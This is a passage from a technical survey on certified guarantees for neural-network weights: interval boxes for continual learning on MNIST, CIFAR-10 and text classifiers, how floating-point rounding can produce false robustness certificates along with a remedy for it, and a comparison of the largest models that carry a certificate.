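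These are averages over 15 runs, and the standard deviation was between 15 and 25 percentage points in the last two rows. The gain in the last row requires some advance knowledge of the new task, which a publisher who wants to permit any future update may not have.

Part of the difficulty is that a network trained on only two digits becomes very confident that every image shows one of them, so its weights have to change a lot before it predicts anything else. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues counter this by feeding it random inputs during the first round of training and penalising confident answers.

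Their main experiments split the ten classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 into five pairs. On MNIST, the entire network could change within the box, but it was small, with two convolutional layers of eight channels and one fully connected layer. On CIFAR-10, only the classifier after a fixed ResNet-18 changed. The updated networks were generally competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. The certified accuracies were lower than those the networks reached, and in one CIFAR-10 setting they were also lower than those of the methods without guarantees.

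The updated weights lie in the box, so their accuracy on the old task is an upper bound on the box's worst-case accuracy. The experiments therefore bracket the worst case, but probably loosely, because the updates were optimized to learn a new task rather than to reduce accuracy on the old one.

Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. Computing the box took 13 of the 27 extra seconds, or about half, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to it.

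Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that a guarantee on unseen data requires held-out examples, but their published algorithm computes the box from the network's training data. Using a separate sample for the final check would fix this.

They also applied the method to text. Several language models turned each text into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, which a linear classifier used to detect hate speech. After training on one collection of online comments, the classifier had to learn from five others without losing its certified accuracy on the first. A second experiment extended a sentiment classifier (positive, neutral or negative) from English to other languages. Most certificates were high enough to be informative. They cover only the linear classifier, for which interval bounds are exact on each example. The language model stays frozen.

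### Exact numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of these certificates assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that even a loose certificate does not necessarily leave enough room for a processor's rounding errors. The paper is about changes to inputs, but the problem also affects certificates for weights.

Murray tested a certifier that bounds the network's sensitivity with norms. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate must come from rounding inside the network. Using specially constructed inputs, a search found false certificates at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, and between about 0.0004 and 0.009 in float16. For ordinary test images and the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3,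 it found none on the three normally trained networks.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the addition in the output biases. This would change almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding erases small differences between scores. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. The search found counterexamples for 24 of them. After a similar change to a CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

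This trick would be less effective against a certificate that lets the output weights vary. Changing one of those weights by e changes a score by e times the activation, which is now around a million, so the certified radius would shrink about as much as the rounding errors grow. A certificate that covers only earlier layers doesn't have this protection, because the added constant cancels in its calculation.

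Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin, one that exceeds the usual sensitivity bound plus an allowance for rounding. The allowance has to hold for every input in the ball, not only at its centre. The method also has to rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format. The method rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and took milliseconds per image. It lost few valid certificates on most of the networks. It lost more on CIFAR-10, but measuring the network's rounding errors with 64-bit arithmetic before deployment recovered most of them. Machine-checked proofs cover the theory but not the Python program that applies it.

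The allowance for a weight ball would have to hold at every weight vector in the ball, since the rounding errors also depend on the weights. Adding the radius to each norm in the formula might be enough. Analog accelerators need a different allowance, because converting between digital values and voltages or currents introduces further errors.

### The largest models with a certificate

Which model is the largest depends on what counts as a certificate.

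| Model | Weights that may vary | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 103 million, all in one layer | the network's own prediction, for 15 of 20 images at 0.01% of the range |
| ResNet-18 | all, about 11 million | median accuracy of noisy copies on watermark images |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all, about 7 billion | average safety score of noisy copies |

Zubair and colleagues' result for VGG19 is the largest here that applies to the network itself and holds with certainty. The other two results allow every weight to change, but they depend on random samples and apply only to copies of the network with added noise.

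No published certificate appears to guarantee the accuracy of an unmodified language model under every change to all its weights within a ball. Evans and Tanner's compression limits for Phi-2 are estimates, and in their text experiments Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify only a small classifier on top of the model. Murray reports that norm-based certification against input changes already scales to models with billions of parameters, so size alone probably does not prevent a similar result for weights. A useful weight certificate would also need bounds that stay tight when uncertain weights multiply uncertain activations across many layers.
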